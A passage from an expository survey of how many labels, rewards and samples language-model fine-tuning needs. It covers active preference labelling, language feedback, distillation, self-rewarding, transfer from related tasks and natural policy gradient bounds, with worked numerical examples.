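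*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive. For each prompt, the algorithm samples 16 responses from the current policy. A hundred small networks, which share most of the reward model, each predict how likely a person is to prefer one response to another. The algorithm then requests a label for the pair of responses on which these predictions vary most.

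Disagreement between the networks is a better criterion for choosing which pairs to label than an uncertain outcome. If every network predicts a 50% chance for each response, the label carries one bit of information, but none of it helps decide which network is right. If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label provides 0.53 bits about which half is right. In one example, where the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

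The experiment used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and up to 200,000 training prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new algorithm matched a standard method that had collected 200,000 labels on responses from the starting model. The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The same simulator judged the final responses, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice the same improvement.

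The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the standard method, because it compared responses from an improving policy. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply, so Asghari and colleagues also had to add a small positive number to every training signal, which prevented the decline. This part of the saving came from correcting a weakness in existing algorithms and had nothing to do with the information in a label.

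The paper measured a tenfold saving at one level of performance, where 20,000 labels matched 200,000 under the standard method. It also projects a thousandfold saving, with a million labels matching a billion. If the projection is right, the saving grows with the number of labels, because the standard method's requirement rises roughly as the new method's requirement raised to the power 2.2. But a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the experiment used, and the projection depends on a fitted curve keeping its shape over that whole range.

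The algorithm saves labels by using more computation. It samples 16 responses to choose each pair and 16 more to update the policy, so 20,000 labels require about 640,000 model samples. SpannerSampling makes the same trade on a much larger scale.

The lower bound on labels for KL-regularised fine-tuning still applies, but the learner can avoid spending labels on pairs that tell it almost nothing.

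### Feedback in words

A reviewer who writes "the third step is wrong" provides more information than one who writes "fail". In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) measure the difference with a version of the eluder dimension. It is still the length of the longest list of actions in which each is independent of those before it, but an action now counts as independent if two hypotheses can fit all the earlier comments and still predict different rewards for it.

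Their main example is a problem with L steps and k options per step, in which a solution earns a reward only if every step is correct. The table applies their formulas, which omit constants.

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension | 20 steps, 2 options | 20 steps, 50 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether all steps are correct | kᴸ | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁴ |
| Position of the first mistake | k · L | 40 | 1,000 |
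| Correction of the first mistake | L | 20 | 20 |
| A complete correct solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that knows where its first mistake is also knows that every earlier step is correct. It can keep those steps and try another option at the faulty one, so it never has to search combinations of steps. The saving is exponential in the number of steps, but this feedback changes the problem, because a person or program has to find the mistake.

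The learner must also understand the comments. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can test whether a hypothesis contradicts a comment, that the comments are correct on average, and that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. If the comments are random text, the dimension is infinite.

A small dimension doesn't by itself guarantee fast learning. The regret of the HELiX algorithm after T rounds is at most of order T^α · √dimension, where α depends on the test for contradictions and is at most ¾. With a dimension of 20 and a target shortfall of 0.1, this amounts to 2,000 rounds if α is ½ but 4 million if α is ¾. In the 20-token task, 4 million rounds is more than it would take to try every string, yet a learner that fixed the first mistake each time would finish after at most 20 failures. The ¾ therefore comes from how general the guarantee is, not from how hard this task is.

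HELiX did consistently better than ordinary step-by-step prompting in experiments with the games Battleship and Minesweeper. These experiments tested how a language model uses comments in its prompt, without changing its weights, so they are indirect evidence about training.

### Learning from a stronger model

On-policy distillation replaces the reviewer with a second language model, the teacher. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Training then reduces

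KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = average of Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where the average is over the student's own responses and y_<t is the text before token t. Every token gets its own signal, and the student needs no reward queries. Bridgewater's researchers used this kind of training to transfer the results of reward training to a tiny adapter.

In the 20-token task, if the teacher has the correct string, its probabilities at the student's first mistake show the right token. Its later probabilities may not help, because they follow a beginning that the teacher would never have written. The teacher's feedback is therefore equivalent to correcting the first mistake, so the student needs at most 20 failed attempts.

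Distillation doesn't eliminate the need for reward data. If the teacher started from the same base model and learned the string from outcome rewards, it needed about 1,000 rollouts to find it. Distillation lets every later student skip those rollouts, but it can't help the first model to learn the task. A student that matches the teacher perfectly also makes the teacher's errors. To do better than the teacher, it needs another source of information, such as rewards from a reliable checker.

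A checker can also reduce the number of worked solutions a learner needs from a teacher. In a second result from Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner can request a complete solution for any prompt, and it uses a checker to find the prompts on which its current models fail. The number of solutions requested falls from about d/ε to about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this means about 1,000 solutions instead of 100,000, although the checker still has to test answers to about 100,000 prompts.

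This saving in rate depends on counting only the final answer. If the student must also reproduce the teacher's reasoning, the requirement goes back to d/ε, because a checker that is given only answers can't identify the prompts where the reasoning is wrong.

### When a model scores its own answers

In self-rewarding, the model judges its own responses, and no outside labels are necessary. Let θ stand for the correct answers. The base model depends on θ through its training data. The self-generated responses and scores depend only on the base model and random numbers, and the new model depends only on these. By the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source,

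I(θ; new model) ≤ I(θ; base model).

Improvement is still possible because the base model may contain information that it rarely uses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response can be computationally intractable. They use log π_ref(y | x) as the self-reward and define sharpening as training that concentrates the model on responses with a high self-reward.

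They tested the idea on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest probability under the model. This was often more accurate than choosing the most likely token at each step. For one model on mathematics problems, correct responses also had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones. Sharpening helps only if correct responses tend to be more probable. If the base model in the 20-token task gives the correct string a probability of 0.001 and some wrong string 0.002, perfect sharpening produces a wrong string every time.

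Sharpening has lower bounds of its own, which count model samples and not rewards. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, describe the starting point by

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / π_ref(most likely response | x).

They count a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its own most likely response a probability of at most one half. For any method that makes a single update from n samples, there is a problem on which the share of failures is at least of order √(κ₀ · log |Π| / n), apart from logarithmic factors. A failure rate of ε therefore takes on the order of

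κ₀ · log |Π| / ε² samples.

With κ₀ = 1,000, log |Π| = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 million, ignoring constants. Long responses can make κ₀ very large. If the most likely response has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 0.9, then κ₀ is at least about 38,000.

The bound depends on how the learner collects its samples. Huang and colleagues, whose framework Fu and colleagues extend, give a similar bound that depends on the base model's coverage. They find that a learner can do better than this bound by adjusting the number of samples as it goes, and that deliberate exploration can also remove the need for good coverage.

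Fu and colleagues argue that repeated updates remove the effect of a poor starting model. Their bound on the failure rate after several rounds is proportional to

(1/√n) · [1/√c + a term with √κ₀ that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, starting model included. So 1/c is at least κ₀, the first term is at least √κ₀, and the whole bound is at least of order √(κ₀/n), however many rounds there are. Repetition may well help in practice, but this guarantee doesn't show that it removes the dependence on the starting model.

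### Related tasks as a source of information

Answers to related tasks can add new information, unlike a model's own scores. *Verification with Transfer* calculates how many checks they save when a checker accepts or rejects only complete answers. If all k-bit answers are equally likely, a learner that must never fail needs up to 2^k − 1 checks, which is 1,048,575 in the 20-token task. Each bit from related tasks can at best halve the number of candidates, so b well-chosen bits reduce the maximum to 2^(k−b) − 1 checks.

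| Bits from related tasks | Checks needed for certain success |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 31 |
| 20 | 0 |

At 20 bits the learner can write down the answer without checking it. If the learner can design the related tasks itself and each returns one bit, the average number of tasks it needs exceeds the information-theoretic minimum by less than two.

Existing tasks are often less convenient. Suppose each task reveals whether one token of the answer equals a hidden bit, which is the same for all tasks and independent of the answer. The first task then gives no information about the answer. Each later task shows whether its token equals the first task's token, so gaining 10 useful bits takes 11 tasks.

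In this theory, finishing the related tasks before attempting the target, as in a traditional curriculum, never increases the maximum number of tasks or checks if the tasks are fixed and the checker is perfect, but it can increase the average. For example, a learner might be 99% sure of one answer, with the remaining 1% spread over 1,024 alternatives. If it checks the likely answer first, it needs an average of only 0.1 bits from related tasks, compared with at least 9.9 if it does those tasks first.

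When the checker is unreliable, the order of checking and doing tasks can also affect accuracy. In one example, the answer is a single bit, and the learner can use the checker once and do one related task once. If both have error rates of 1%, a learner that uses the checker's reply to choose the task is wrong once in 10,000 cases, while the best learner that does the task first is wrong once in 200.

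All of this assumes that the learner can use all the information it receives. In an experiment, a small transformer used all the bits it received when the hidden state had 5 dimensions, but none with 11 dimensions and a fixed training budget.

### How close are present algorithms to the minimum?

For one policy-gradient method, there is now a nearly exact answer in a simple setting. Natural policy gradient, which influenced the widely used training algorithm PPO, updates a policy by

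π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(η · Q(s, a)),

where η is the step size and Q(s, a) is the average future reward after action a in state s under the old policy. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, study tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The learner knows the rewards but not the transitions, and it may test any action in any state. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method finds a policy within ε of the best on average after

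S · A · H⁴ / ε² transition queries,

and no algorithm can improve on this rate, even if it chooses its queries adaptively.

The hard problems contain a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Every action leads there with a small probability, at most of order 1/H, but at each state and step one action may have a slightly higher probability. If the difference is of order α, a learner that always misses the better action loses about αH² in reward over the episode. To keep this loss below ε, it must detect a difference of about ε/H². Because reaching the rewarding state is rare, this takes about (1/H) / (ε/H²)² = H³/ε² tests of each action. There are S · A · H combinations of state, action and step, which gives the formula.

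The guarantees that Barua and Khodadadian list for earlier policy-gradient methods in this setting contain factors such as H²⁸ and 1/ε⁸. A poor guarantee may therefore reflect the analysis, or a particular version of the method, more than policy gradients in general.

The result reveals little about how many rewards a language model needs, because it assumes known rewards and unknown transitions, and fine-tuning reverses this. If every prefix in the 20-token task counts as a state, the formula gives over 30 trillion transition queries for ε = 0.1, but fine-tuning needs none of them. The setting is also tabular, so the learner stores a separate entry for each state and action, and nothing it learns about one state carries over to another. It has no base model to start from, and it doesn't face the problem of exploration because it can test any state.

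The same paper also gives a limit on computation, which is separate from the limit on data. Even when the learner knows everything about the task, natural policy gradient with a constant step size of 1/H may need on the order of H²/ε updates. For H = 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 4,000 updates, none of which uses new observations.

For outcome rewards, a rough calculation on the 20-token task indicates how much data a better update rule could save. A learner that samples from the base model needs 1,000 rollouts on average to find the correct string, and could then stop. Suppose instead that each success only doubles the odds of the correct string, and that failures change nothing. The second success then takes about 500 more rollouts, the third about 250, and reaching a pass rate of one half takes about 2,000 in total. If each success raises the odds by only 10%, the total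 is about 11,000. So on a single isolated prompt, a better update rule could reduce the number of rollouts by a factor of about 2 in the first case and 11 in the second. To reduce the 1,000 rollouts needed to find the first success, the learner needs better coverage or additional information.

Nobody knows the covering number of the right reward class for human preferences, so nobody can calculate the minimum number of labels for a real training run. Experiments can still put an upper limit on it. Asghari and colleagues succeeded with fewer than 20,000 labels, so the minimum for their task is below 20,000, and the standard method used at least ten times as many labels as necessary. Their experiment doesn't show how much further the number could fall.
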